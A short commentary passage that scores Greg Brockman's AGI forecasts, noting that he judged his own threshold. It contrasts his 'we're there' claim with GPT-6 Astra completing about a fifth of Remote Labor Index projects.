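Forecasts are hard to score when the forecaster also decides what counts as AGI, as Brockman did. In April he told Kantrowitz that OpenAI was "70-80%" of the way to AGI, and that it was "extremely clear" AGI would arrive within the next couple of years. He admitted that the threshold for AGI was more "a vibe" than science. Five months later he told reporters, "I think we're there." By his own judgment, his April forecast had been too cautious by about a year and a half.

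In the April interview, however, he also said that the AGI he expected would still be uneven but would be able to do "almost any intellectual task of how you use your computer", which is close to a test. GPT-6 Astra, the model he was launching when he said "we're there", completed about a fifth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark made up almost entirely of work people do at a computer.
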